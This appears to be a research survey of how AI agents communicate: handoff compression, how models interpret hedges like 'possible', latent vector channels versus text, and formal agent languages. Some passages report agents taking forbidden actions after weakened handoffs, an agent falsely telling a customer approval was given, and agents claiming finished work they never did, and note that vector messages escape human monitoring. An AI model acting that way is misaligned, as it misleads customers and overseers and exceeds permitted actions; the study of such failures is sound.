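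Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such cases, and the reviewer had correctly found the obstacle in all of them. When the handoff stated the obstacle in full, the next agent never took a forbidden action. After several steps of compression, 97.2 per cent of handoffs had weakened or lost the obstacle, and the next agent took a forbidden action in 31.9 per cent of cases. Handoffs that left the matter for someone else to settle were weakened less often (76.7 per cent) but led to forbidden actions nearly twice as often (60.8 per cent).

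These rates don't show how often the problem arises in practice. The researchers chose conditions that put pressure on the requirement, and they simulated the longer chains within a single model response. They also had the receiving agent treat the handoff as authoritative and not stop for caveats alone. Under those rules, the receiver arguably read the message correctly, and the fault was in what the sender had written.

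Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and tested two repairs, with two versions of the receiving agent acting on each handoff. Restoring the full description of the obstacle raised the share of cases in which the agent recognised it from 6.2 to 99.2 per cent, and cut forbidden actions from 85.2 per cent to none. Telling the agent to check for authorisation, without repairing the handoffs, cut forbidden actions to 1.6 per cent. A developer who checked only the final action would have thought both systems sound, but with the second repair the next agent would still inherit a handoff that called the approval optional.

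In 96 of the 150 business runs in *EAIR*, information about a decision or an approval changed as agents passed it on. Agents stopped the error before it reached the customer in 60 of those 96 runs. In one run where the error did reach the customer, the agent that falsely told the customer that approval had been given had noticed earlier that it was missing.

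## Measurements of what vague and hedged words mean to different models

An agent can repeat a hedge exactly and still mislead the next agent if the two read different amounts of doubt into it. People also read hedges differently. According to *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), Sherman Kent of the CIA did the first systematic study, surveying people on the probabilities they attached to "words of estimative probability". The blog A Smart Bear lists some of the resulting values, including 93 per cent for "almost certain", with a range of 87 to 99, and 75 per cent for "probable".

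Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined 20 studies of the probabilities people assign to 52 expressions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses their results as its human benchmark and reports that the studies broadly agreed on most words, with "possible" as the notable exception. Some readers put "possible" near zero, presumably because they took it to mean only that the event couldn't be ruled out. Others put it near 50 per cent, presumably because they took it to mean that the event might well happen. The benchmark's average of about 37 per cent is not close to either group's estimate. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people used the word for anything from 17 to 89 per cent. People also adjust for what is at stake. In one experiment, they took "possible" to mean a higher probability for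 deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

Models can disagree about a hedge without doing any worse than people. Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, treat hedging as a game in which one player turns a probability into a phrase and the other tries to recover the number. For 23 phrases, GPT-4's answers were at least as close to people's answers as people's answers were to one another. Matching human agreement is a low standard for a protocol, though, because a developer would not accept a number format that two programs decode 20 points apart, even if two people might differ by as much.

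### Nineteen models and eleven expressions

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to rate, from 0 to 100, the probability of an event described with each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each question ten times. The models ranged from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer releases have since overtaken.

On average, the models' values were close to the human ones. The words fell in the same order, and the values were almost identical for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the other words, the models' values were somewhat higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. This word also varied most from one model to another.

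Opposites fit together better for models than for people. If μ(w) is the average value for a word and μ(w̄) the value for its opposite, the gap is

D = μ(w) + μ(w̄) − 100

The probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 15 points less than 100% in the human benchmark, and about 4 points less for the average model. Rewording "the repair is likely to fail" as "the repair is unlikely to work" therefore raises the implied chance of failure by 15 points for people but by only about 4 for the average model. Agents routinely make such changes when they summarise one another's reports, so this result supports using natural language between them, although the gap varied a good deal between models.

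A second prompt asked for a short reason along with each number. Most models then gave more consistent numbers across runs, but Petridis and colleagues report that the models differed more from one another. Small open-weight models such as Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B, for instance, moved away from the human values for "possible" and "probable". Several stronger models had given nearly the same number for "possible" every time but began to vary when they had to explain it, perhaps because explaining brought up both of the ways people read the word.

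Explaining also introduced new mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale and put "impossible" at 90. In one run, gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a 1 because it was estimating how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing. Telling each agent to think carefully about a hedge may therefore make each one more predictable without making the team agree on what the hedge means.

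### A number turned into a word and back

A third test resembles a short message between two copies of the same model. The model turned a number x into a word or short phrase, then in a separate call turned that back into a number x̂. The error is |x − x̂|.

Two reference points help to interpret the results. A model that always answered 50, whatever the phrase, would be off by 25 points on average. A model that used only k different numbers would be off by at least 25/k points on average, because even with perfect spacing each number has to cover a band 100/k wide, and the average distance from the middle of a band is a quarter of its width.

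| Model | Different numbers used (k) | Unavoidable error (25/k) | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

The strongest models lost about five points when they turned a probability into a word and back. Four small models did worse than if they had always answered 50, and Petridis and colleagues could not distinguish Mistral 7B's answers from chance. This matters for teams that give routine work to small models to save money. In the test, the same model chose the word and decoded it. Having GPT-5.5 choose the word and Claude Haiku decode it would be closer to what happens in a team of different models.

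Older results suggest that the language of the message matters too. Tang and colleagues gave Chinese prompts to GPT-3.5 and to ERNIE-4, a model trained mostly on Chinese text, and the two models' medians for "almost certain" differed by 11.5 points. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" changed by 40 points when the prompts switched from English to Chinese, though the translation may account for much of that.

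### One hedge, two actions

Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, give figures for individual models, which show how such differences could change a decision. In March 2025 they asked four chatbots what percentage various terms stood for in descriptions of medical risk. The human values come from their earlier review of other studies.

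| Term | People | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 17.7% | 18.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| Possible | 43.3% | 24.7% | 55.5% | 13.8% | 26.2% |
| Common | 58.7% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Likely | 71.9% | 67.5% | 74.2% | 66.8% | 67.8% |
| Very likely | 84.3% | 77.0% | 90.0% | 82.8% | 79.0% |

Suppose an auditing agent writes "it is possible that this invoice is fraudulent" to two payment agents, one running on Gemini 2.0 and the other on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both have instructions to hold any payment with at least a 40 per cent chance of fraud. If they interpret "possible" as these models did in the medical questions, the Gemini agent will put the chance at 55.5 per cent and the Claude agent at 26.2 per cent. The Gemini agent will then hold the payment and the Claude agent will make it, and both can truthfully report that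 they applied the 40 per cent rule.

If the auditor had written "likely", both agents would have held the payment. But with a threshold of 70 per cent, they would have acted differently on "likely" too, because one read it as 74.2 per cent and the other as 67.8. Two agents act differently whenever the threshold falls between their readings. If the threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, the chance of this would equal the gap between the readings, which is 29.3 per cent for "possible" and 6.4 per cent for "likely".

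The four models differed by at most 13 points on six of the study's ten terms, but by 37 to 49 points on the other four ("possible", "common", "very common" and "usual"). A sender that avoided those four words would remove most of the disagreement without knowing which model would read the message, much as one repair worked for every receiver in Yang and colleagues' experiment. "Common" has an extra complication, similar to the one with "high-risk", because European guidance on side effects defines it as 1 to 10 per cent. The models may have mixed this definition with the everyday one in different proportions.

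These figures are a limited guide to how agents behave. Jackson and colleagues had to instruct the models to give a number. When they asked as a patient might, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini gave none about 93 per cent of the time, and an agent that never turns a hedge into a number may act on it in a way the figures don't predict. The numbers also depended on context, as anxious wording or a more severe condition significantly changed them for 33 of the 40 combinations of model and term. The gap between models and people varied between studies, so a developer could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. Jackson and colleagues' four models averaged 30 per cent for "possible", below the human figure, while Petridis and colleagues' models averaged above it.

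### When the receiver already has an opinion

A hedge in a handoff conveys how sure the sender is, but the receiver may have its own view. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether models distinguish a speaker's certainty from their own. They wrote sentences in which, for example, Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, and asked how probable the statement was from Maria's point of view. A reader could not know whether the statement was true, so the answer had to come from the hedge. Seven of the ten models matched the typical human answers better than the average person did.

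Belem and colleagues then used general-knowledge statements, half true and half false. The correct reading of "Maria believes it is likely" doesn't depend on whether Maria is right. Yet the six best models rated the speaker's confidence 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, a much larger gap than people showed. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. On a further 400 statements, nine of the ten models showed gaps of about 6 to 17 points.

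The same bias appeared in ChatGPT's writing. Belem and colleagues asked it for a headline about scientists who thought it "probable" that human activity was the main driver of climate change, and it wrote that they "conclude" this. When the scientists thought it "probable" that early vaccination raised the risk of autism, it described the link as "possible". Both changes bring the headline closer to the truth, but they misstate what the scientists believed, which is what an agent relaying a message should report.

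This is a misreading in the strict sense, and the sender can't prevent it by choosing a better word unless it knows what the receiver believes. In a team, the bias would weaken the warnings that a receiver finds most surprising. For example, an agent whose records describe a supplier as sound may take another agent's "possibly insolvent" to express almost no concern. The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and the newer results from Petridis and colleagues can't show whether the bias has faded, because they deliberately tested the words alone, without speakers or statements.

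### Words that have to become settings

Agents also send instructions containing a vague word that must be turned into a number for a tool. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to have architects spend more time on innovation, using one of ten words, such as "slightly" or "substantially", to describe the increase. The model used a tool to set the share of working time. The ten words produced only five typical settings. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50 per cent in all 30 runs. "Moderately" produced a lower setting, 45 per cent, while "drastically" and "dramatically" produced 70 per cent.

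Half of all working time seems an odd reading of "slightly more", but the request in this version did not state the current share, so the model had no figure to go slightly above. Fifty per cent may also be this model's default when someone asks for more. Tabach did not test a request without an intensity word, which could have checked this. Either way, a sender that knows the current share but forgets to state it could cause a large change by asking for "slightly more".

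When the request did state the current share, the choice of word mattered most when that share was low. From 0 or 5 per cent, strong words led to settings about 40 points higher than weak ones. From 50 per cent the difference was 5 points, and from 75 per cent all ten words led to the same setting of 80. People would probably also make smaller changes when the share has less room to rise.

Near the limit, however, the behaviour changed. Starting from 89 per cent, weak words still led to small increases, but "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" led to no action in any run. The model usually explained that the allocations had to sum to 100. "Dramatically" led to no action in 29 of 30 runs, whereas "drastically" led to an increase in 28 of 30, so a sender that treats the two words as synonyms could misjudge whether the model will act.

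Tabach's results from one small model show that a sender can't predict its action from the word alone. Raising the temperature made the settings more varied but did not restore the distinctions between the weak words. Tabach tested no other models and no people, so the results don't show that models differ from people or from each other.

### "Urgent", "high-risk" and "brief"

The evidence is less direct for the vague words common in everyday handoffs. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) compared several models' answers to the same questions under normal and urgent prompts. The models generally used fewer tokens when the prompt was urgent, but by differing amounts, and Qwen-72B shortened its answers most consistently. Five of six models were also more accurate on a set of difficult science questions when the prompt was urgent. The experiment did not test whether the models would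 agree on which jobs are urgent.

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), a model labelled crisis scenarios on a scale from "not urgent" to "critical", and its label for the same scenario changed with the language of the prompt. Human participants largely agreed with one another, whatever their language. Two agents that work in different languages could therefore give the same emergency different priorities, even if they run on the same model.

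The closest evidence on "high-risk" is about "low risk". In Maloney and colleagues' investment questions, GPT-4 gave "low risk" a markedly different probability than the median person did, possibly because the phrase doesn't specify which outcome the risk refers to. A low-risk investment has a low chance of loss and therefore a fairly high chance of a gain, while a low-risk side effect is one that seldom occurs. A policy agent that writes "high-risk" likewise doesn't specify which outcome it means or what threshold it is using.

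"Soon" and "brief" also have no fixed scale, and models may use different ones. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, a study of advice on brain aneurysms, GPT-5.4 wrote about 98 words per answer and Claude Opus 4.6 about 240. If each model interprets "brief" as somewhat shorter than its usual answer, Claude Opus 4.6 could follow an instruction to be brief and still write more than GPT-5.4 does when given no such instruction.

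### Whether a sender's hedges carry information

Agreeing on what hedges mean helps little if senders don't hedge when they are likely to be wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions and recorded whether each answer was correct and whether it was hedged. The models didn't hedge in 75.3 per cent of their wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0 per cent compared with 40.2 per cent).

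A hedge therefore carried only a little information, as measured by the conditional entropy that Chu and Shen used for lost evidence. About 44 per cent of the answers were wrong, so a reader who knows nothing else has 0.99 bits of uncertainty about whether a given answer is wrong. Calculated from the study's totals, knowing whether the answer contains a hedge lowers this to about 0.97 bits, a reduction of only about 2 per cent.

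The 75.3 per cent figure depends on how the raters defined a hedge. They counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but classed "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so some of the answers counted as unhedged may contain words that Kent surveyed. The raters at first agreed only moderately about the wording (a kappa of 0.498), and reached full agreement after rereading the definitions. The models also had instructions to be concise, which may have discouraged them from hedging.

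Sadi and colleagues also removed the key reference from each question, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7 per cent of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0 per cent of the time. Only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption about it. Wrong answers contained hedges about as often when the question was incomplete (27.3 per cent) as when it was complete (22.3 per cent). A sender that leaves out a fact would therefore often get back a guess that sounds like an informed answer.

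Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, estimated the probability each hedge should stand for from how often the answers containing it are right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the best fit for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people. For "almost certain" it was 0.677, compared with 0.920. These values reflect how GPT-4o uses the phrases in its own answers and don't show how it would read them in another agent's message. In Jackson and colleagues' test, ChatGPT-4o read "very likely" as 77 per cent. A model can evidently read a phrase much as people do and still use it in answers that are right far less often than that reading implies.

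Some of the fitted values look unreliable. "Likely" came out at 0, well below "can", and three quite different phrases share the value 0.355, which suggests that the data contained few examples of each. Still, when Duan and colleagues applied the values fitted to one model to another model's answers, they separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance (0.60 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance). The models seem to use many hedges in similar ways, but not similarly enough for one table of values to suit them all.

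Hedging also varies with factors unrelated to the evidence. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty either in words or in numbers, or not at all. In strict hierarchies, such as a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers. In the aneurysm study, GPT-5.4 used 1.35 hedges per 100 words when the patient feared the treatment and 1.03 when the patient feared a rupture. Developers routinely write roles into agents' instructions, so a subagent told it reports to a demanding manager may hedge differently for that reason alone.

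### Numbers in place of words

One remedy is for agents to send the number instead of a word. Research on medicine leaflets supports this for human readers. The review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study in which 120 patients taking statins put the chance of a "common" side effect at 34.2 per cent on average, but at 8.1 per cent when they saw the numerical equivalent. For "rare", the estimates were 18.0 and 2.1 per cent. Tabach's model also entered exactly the figure requested whenever a request contained one. If the auditing agent had written "a 30 per cent chance of fraud", both payment agents would have classed the invoice as below their threshold.

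Another option is to keep the words but give each a set meaning. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to choose hedges from a table that links phrases to levels of confidence, based on a review of how people interpret 35 expressions. The sentences remain natural, but the table helps only if the receiver uses it too, just as aviation's fixed phrases work because both speaker and listener have learned them. Having an official definition wasn't enough for "common", which all of Jackson and colleagues' models put above the definition's upper limit of 10 per cent.

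Confidence stated as a number can still be inaccurate. Ulmer and colleagues found that models' stated figures were off by as much as 44 per cent on average in some settings. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* compared 80 models and found that the uncertainty a model expresses in words was a better signal than the confidence it states as a number or the probabilities it assigns to its own tokens. Sadi and colleagues' results show that the words are still a weak signal, but a developer who requires a number in place of a hedge may be getting less reliable information.

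Figures can also suggest more knowledge than the sender has. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat 50 as a round number and 52 as a precise one. An agent that writes "52 per cent" may have no better grounds than one that writes "possible", but the vaguer word at least shows that the estimate is rough. A range such as 20 to 50 per cent is more honest, but it brings back the original difficulty because the payment agents' 40 per cent rule doesn't cover it.

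Stating a probability as a number doesn't define the event it refers to. Two agents can agree on "a 30 per cent chance of fraud" but disagree about whether a duplicate invoice counts as fraud. Exact probabilities can also leave out facts needed for a joint decision, as in Chu and Shen's connector orders.

Finally, a receiver may have the right number and not act on it. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had agents negotiate under a time limit. They closed more deals when every turn carried a vague reminder of urgency, with no figures, than when every turn showed the exact time remaining. In the invoice example, the auditor could avoid the conversion by writing "hold this payment for review", if it knows the rule the payment agents are supposed to follow.

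## Theoretical arguments about natural language as a medium for agents

Even the strongest models in Petridis and colleagues' test lost about five points when they turned a probability into a word and back. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that losses of this kind are inherent to natural language and that better prompts can't remove them.

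### The compression argument

Inside a language model, the text it has read takes the form of vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The model turns them into words only when it writes. Zhou and colleagues call the internal state h and the step from state to text f. Many different states can produce the same sentence, so an agent that receives the sentence can't work back to the exact state behind it:

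sender's state h → text f(h) → receiver's estimate ĥ, where ĥ almost never equals h

The receiver acts on its estimate and bases its own message on it. Zhou and colleagues argue that the errors build up over a conversation, until agents that began with the same goal are pursuing different ones. They add up the squared distance between h and ĥ over all turns and argue that the total can't reach zero while agents write in ordinary language.

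*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of alternatives to text, reports that one token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while the vector from which the model chooses it has room for more than 40,000. But these are capacities, and a message usually has many tokens. A model also computes its vectors from the text it has read, so a second copy of the model that reads the same text will compute the same vectors, apart from rounding differences. If the sender can forward its source in full to such a copy, nothing is lost, whereas summarising the source loses information.

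Nor does the receiver need to recover the sender's whole state. A policy agent and an execution agent have different jobs, so their states ought to differ. What matters is whether the message keeps the distinctions that affect what the receiver should do. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, makes this condition exact. Let C(x) be the set of valid actions in situation x, and φ(x) a summary of x. Someone who has only the summary can judge every proposed action correctly if and only if

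φ(x) = φ(x′) implies C(x) = C(x′)

A summary must never merge two situations that allow different actions. Suppose a team may run 20 commands. The summary "some runs are left" does not distinguish ten left from one left, but a request for five runs is valid only in the first case. "Ten runs are left" is just as short and loses nothing that matters to the request. Written specifications can be exact in this sense, as account numbers and computer programs are.

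The claim about accumulating errors is also weaker than it looks, because a sum of squared distances grows with every imperfect turn by definition, whether or not the agents' work gets worse. In Zeng's relay experiment, the stronger model kept all twelve facts through six rewrites once it was told to convey every fact. Zhou and colleagues also blame language when agents report finishing work they never did, but that is a failure of execution, and an agent could make the same false report in vectors.

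The argument is strongest when the sender can't yet tell what will matter, as in the text games with hidden rules. Passing on more of the sender's state might have helped there, but the full written record was enough, so even this case is stronger evidence against short notes than against English.

### Passing vectors instead of words

Zhou and colleagues want future models to exchange arrays of numbers that encode state, plans and intentions, and think this will require training the models in a new way. Other researchers have tried to pass vectors between existing models, an approach they call latent communication.

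Most of these methods use the key-value cache. As a model reads, each layer computes two vectors for every token: a key, which helps later tokens find it, and a value, which holds the content they take from it. The model stores both in the cache so it doesn't have to process the text again. If a sender passes its cache to another copy of the same model, the copy can continue as if it had read the text itself. Between different models, a small trained network called an adapter first converts the sender's keys and values into the receiver's format. Other methods send the output of a layer, or a blend of the vectors for several possible next words, which keeps alternatives that would be lost if the sender wrote only one word.

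Sending a cache instead of a message can save time, because the sender doesn't have to write a message and the receiver doesn't have to read one. But caches are large, and Liu's survey points out that this method is faster only if the time saved exceeds the time needed to set up the transfer, send the cache, convert it and insert it.

*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) reported higher accuracy and better efficiency than text. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, checked whether such gains came from the content of the messages. They compared the receiver's accuracy with the right message (A_M), with a message about an unrelated question (A_D) and with no message (A_R):

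gain from the whole system = A_M − A_R

gain from the message's content = A_M − A_D

In five tests of two earlier methods, the first gain reached 15.44 points, but the second never exceeded 0.60. The receiver did nearly as well with vectors about the wrong question. With Cache-to-Cache, the trained adapter seems to have improved the receiver regardless of what the sender sent.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found more mixed results. On one set of mathematics problems, receiving vectors raised a small Qwen model's score by 15.00 points, and vectors from a different problem still raised it by 8.33. On an easier set, receiving any vectors lowered the score by 6.17 points and the right content added back 5.17, so the score fell slightly overall.

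Wu and colleagues' own method sends the vectors that form while the sender drafts an answer, and here the content clearly matters. These are the scores on a general-knowledge test when a model with 8 billion parameters helped one with half a billion:

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.45% |
| Receiver with vectors about another question | 36.40% |
| Receiver with the sender's draft as text | 72.05% |
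| Sender alone | 75.04% |
| Receiver with vectors from the sender's draft | 78.04% |

Across 35 such comparisons, vectors beat text by an average of 5.85 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that the vectors preserve information that the words lose. The vectors may, for example, reflect how close the sender came to another answer. But some of the lead may come from training, because the researchers trained the adapter to help the receiver produce correct answers and didn't train the receiver to use drafts as text.

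When each model held half of the evidence, vectors beat text in all 14 comparisons, by an average of 6.41 points. But in seven of them, one of the models did better alone with its own half than the receiver did with the sender's help.

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger lead for vectors over text. Two agents each read a document, and a third had to answer a question that needed both. In one configuration, the third agent gave the exact answer 55.97 per cent of the time from vectors and 23.84 per cent from text. Compression can't explain this lead, because the text version forwarded the complete documents. The adapter had been trained on this task, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

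### Different models and unreadable messages

Two models may differ in how many layers they have, how long their vectors are, how they split text into tokens and how they mark a token's position. Even when the formats match, the same numbers can stand for different things, because each model learned its own internal representations in training. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) cites research that found that models' features are broadly comparable but that simply pairing up their layers doesn't work. The method in *Think Before You Speak* (2026) doesn't require training an adapter, but it needs caches of the same dimensions, and the experiments used only models that split text in the same way.

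Chen and colleagues got a Mistral model's vectors to work in a Qwen model. When the receiver couldn't see the question, vectors worked better than text on the three kinds of task used in training but worse on three others. Each pair of models also needs its own adapter in each direction, so ten models would need 90. A developer also needs access to the inside of both models, which companies that sell only the use of a model don't normally give. Vectors therefore move the problem of two models reading the same message differently into the adapter, where it is harder to see.

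People also can't read messages that agents send as caches or vectors. Anyone reading Sun and colleagues' handoffs could see that a required approval had become a formality, but nobody could see that change by looking at a cache. Liu's survey cites evidence that checks on the visible text can miss tampering with the vectors sent alongside it. *HyLaT* (2026) combines text with vectors so that people can follow part of the exchange, but they still can't read the vectors. Zhou and colleagues accept that natural language has irreplaceable advantages for monitoring and debugging, and leave open how to keep them. People can miss misunderstandings in text too, since reading "high-risk" in a log doesn't show them that two agents apply different thresholds.

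### What natural language offers

Agents that use English share many expectations before they exchange any messages. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) describe membership in a community as one way a group comes to share knowledge. Licensed drivers, for example, all know what a red light means, and all know that the others know. The equivalent for computers is information that each one has before it joins the system. Pretraining plays a similar role for language models, although the measurements of "possible" show that the resulting expectations match only roughly.

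Agents can also use English to say things that no developer foresaw. The phone agent in the AppWorld trace could have reported the rule about usernames without anyone having created a field for it. A sender can also use English to define its terms, for example by writing "by high-risk I mean any transfer to a new supplier".

Natural language also lets agents repair a misunderstanding. A receiver can ask which transfers count, and the sender can correct a wrong answer. In the cache methods described above, the sender passes vectors in one direction, and the receiver has no comparable way to ask what they meant. Repair in English still requires someone to notice the problem, and a silent misreading gives no sign that anything is wrong.

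### Agreement on every case tested

A developer might try to rule out such misreadings by testing both agents on the same examples. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a similar situation, in which a linguist meets speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist can only point, ask and record whether they agree. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quine, Willard Van Orman* defines a sentence's stimulus meaning for a person by the kinds of stimulation that would prompt that person to assent to it.

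Schoenegger and colleagues adapt this idea to agents and use it to build a protocol for certifying terms. For each term, they record which events an agent would apply it to, which it would refuse to apply it to, and which it gives no verdict on. These records rely only on observable behaviour, whereas some older agent languages defined messages by what the sender believed and intended.

A test can cover only some of the possible events. If two agents disagree about "high-risk" on 1 per cent of transfers, a test of 300 randomly chosen transfers still has about a 5 per cent chance of finding no disagreement (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Finding none is good evidence that disagreement is rare among transfers like those sampled. It doesn't show that the agents mean the same thing by "high-risk", and it is weak evidence about new kinds of transfer.

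Quine himself drew a more radical conclusion, that there are always alternative translations and no objective fact decides between them (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*). "Gavagai" might mean a rabbit or an attached part of a rabbit, since whenever one is present, so is the other. A developer can ignore a difference in meaning that could never affect an action, but many differences have no effect only until a new case arises. If one agent takes "customer" to mean a person and another takes it to mean an account, they will agree on every count until somebody opens a second account. Exchanging vectors instead of text doesn't remove the problem, because researchers can also test an adapter on only finitely many inputs.

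### Why acknowledgements never finish the job

Two agents that mean the same thing by every word may still be unable to coordinate perfectly if messages can get lost. The computer scientist Jim Gray posed this problem in 1978 using two generals on separate hills who want to attack an enemy in the valley. Neither will attack unless sure that the other will too. They communicate through messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture.

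The first general sends "attack at dawn". If the message arrives, the second general knows the plan, but the first doesn't know that it arrived. The second therefore sends an acknowledgement, but can't be sure that it arrived. If the first general acknowledges the acknowledgement, the first can't be sure that this reply arrived either.

Halpern and Moses describe this as a ladder of knowledge. Write Eφ for "everyone knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. A fact is common knowledge when every level holds:

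Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and so on without end

Each message that arrives can add to the chain of what each general knows about the other's knowledge, but no finite number of messages completes it. *Common knowledge revisited* gives two theorems that together show the coordinated attack problem is unsolvable. First, if a protocol never lets one general attack alone, then whenever they attack, it must be common knowledge that they are attacking. Second, when delivery isn't guaranteed, messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them. A protocol that never lets one general attack alone therefore never lets either general attack.

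The result applies to messages in any medium, including vectors. As *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes, it also assumes that the generals have no plan to attack at the start. If they had agreed before separating to attack at dawn, they would have needed no messenger. Similarly, a developer can put a definition or a default action into both agents' instructions before the run begins.

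Most handoffs need much less than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses give the example of a computer that sends a packet and keeps a copy. Once an acknowledgement arrives, the sender knows the packet was delivered and can safely delete the copy, even if the receiver never learns that the acknowledgement got through. If no acknowledgement comes, the sender can resend the packet. They also show that agents can often attain weaker forms of common knowledge, which are enough for actions that happen eventually or within a fixed time of each other.

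When two agents must act together, they can make a mismatch unlikely. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) examines a method that George Varghese and Nancy Lynch devised. One general secretly picks a random number from 1 to R and includes it in the messages, which the two exchange for R rounds. Each general tracks their level of knowledge (knowing something, knowing that the other knows it, and so on) and attacks only if that level reaches the secret number. Their levels never differ by more than one, so they act differently only if the secret number is the level that one has reached and the other has not. The chance of this is at most 1/R, provided that the cause of any message losses doesn't depend on the secret number. The paper includes a proof that no method can guarantee a lower chance. With 100 rounds, the risk is at most 1 per cent, which would be acceptable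 for many business tasks but not for all.

### When every agent is right and the team is wrong

Reliable delivery and shared meanings still don't guarantee a good result. Heng proves that an agent can always choose a valid action if and only if, for everything it might observe, all the situations that would look that way to it have at least one valid action in common. If y is what the agent observes, the condition is

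⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all situations x that would produce y

If k situations look identical to an agent and no action is valid in more than one of them, the agent can't guarantee a success rate above 1/k, even by choosing at random. The same limit applies to a team whose combined observations don't distinguish the situations, because discussion can only pool facts that its members already have.

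Heng tested this with tasks in which several teams change, undo and restore one shared setting. A language model solved all 40 when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, three histories looked the same, and the model solved between 12 and 17, which was not significantly better than guessing. Longer reasoning, voting and separate roles didn't help. Adding one English sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40, so the obstacle was the missing fact, not the language.

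Agents can make decisions that are each correct locally but combine into an error. For example, two agents share a $10 budget, and neither has spent anything. Each checks its own spending, sees that it can afford $6 and spends it, for a total of $12. Neither misread the budget or made an arithmetic mistake, but neither could tell from what it saw whether the other was about to spend. Separate $5 limits would prevent the overspend, as would a central ledger that approves each purchase before it goes through.

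Heng's experiment set a limit of 20 commands for each team as a whole. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five runs, and teams that could see the running total exceeded it in four of five. With so few runs, that difference could easily be chance, but the four overruns show that seeing an accurate total wasn't enough to keep teams within the limit. When software refused the twenty-first command, every team stayed within the limit, and average progress on the task did not fall.

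## The record of the formal agent languages KQML and FIPA-ACL

In the 1990s, researchers tried to make messages between agents as exact as commands defined in code. The agents of that time were ordinary programs, such as price servers and factory schedulers. They could not read English, so their designers gave them special languages. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a research effort that DARPA, the US defence research agency, began around 1990. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body of companies and universities, then developed a closely similar language, the FIPA Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL).

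### Messages as acts

Both languages draw on the speech-act theory of the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle. Its main idea is that people do things by speaking. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a football referee who says "foul" and so makes it a foul, while a fan who posts the same word online only reports one, perhaps wrongly. The two utterances have the same content but differ in the type of act, which philosophers call illocutionary force.

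One act can also take many forms. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) gives the example of "Can you pass the salt?", which has the form of a question but is a request. It also lists Searle's five classes of speech act:

- representatives, which assert something;
- directives, which try to get the hearer to do something;
- commissives, which commit the speaker to do something;
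- expressives, which express a state of mind;
- declarations, which change a state of affairs, as the referee's call does.

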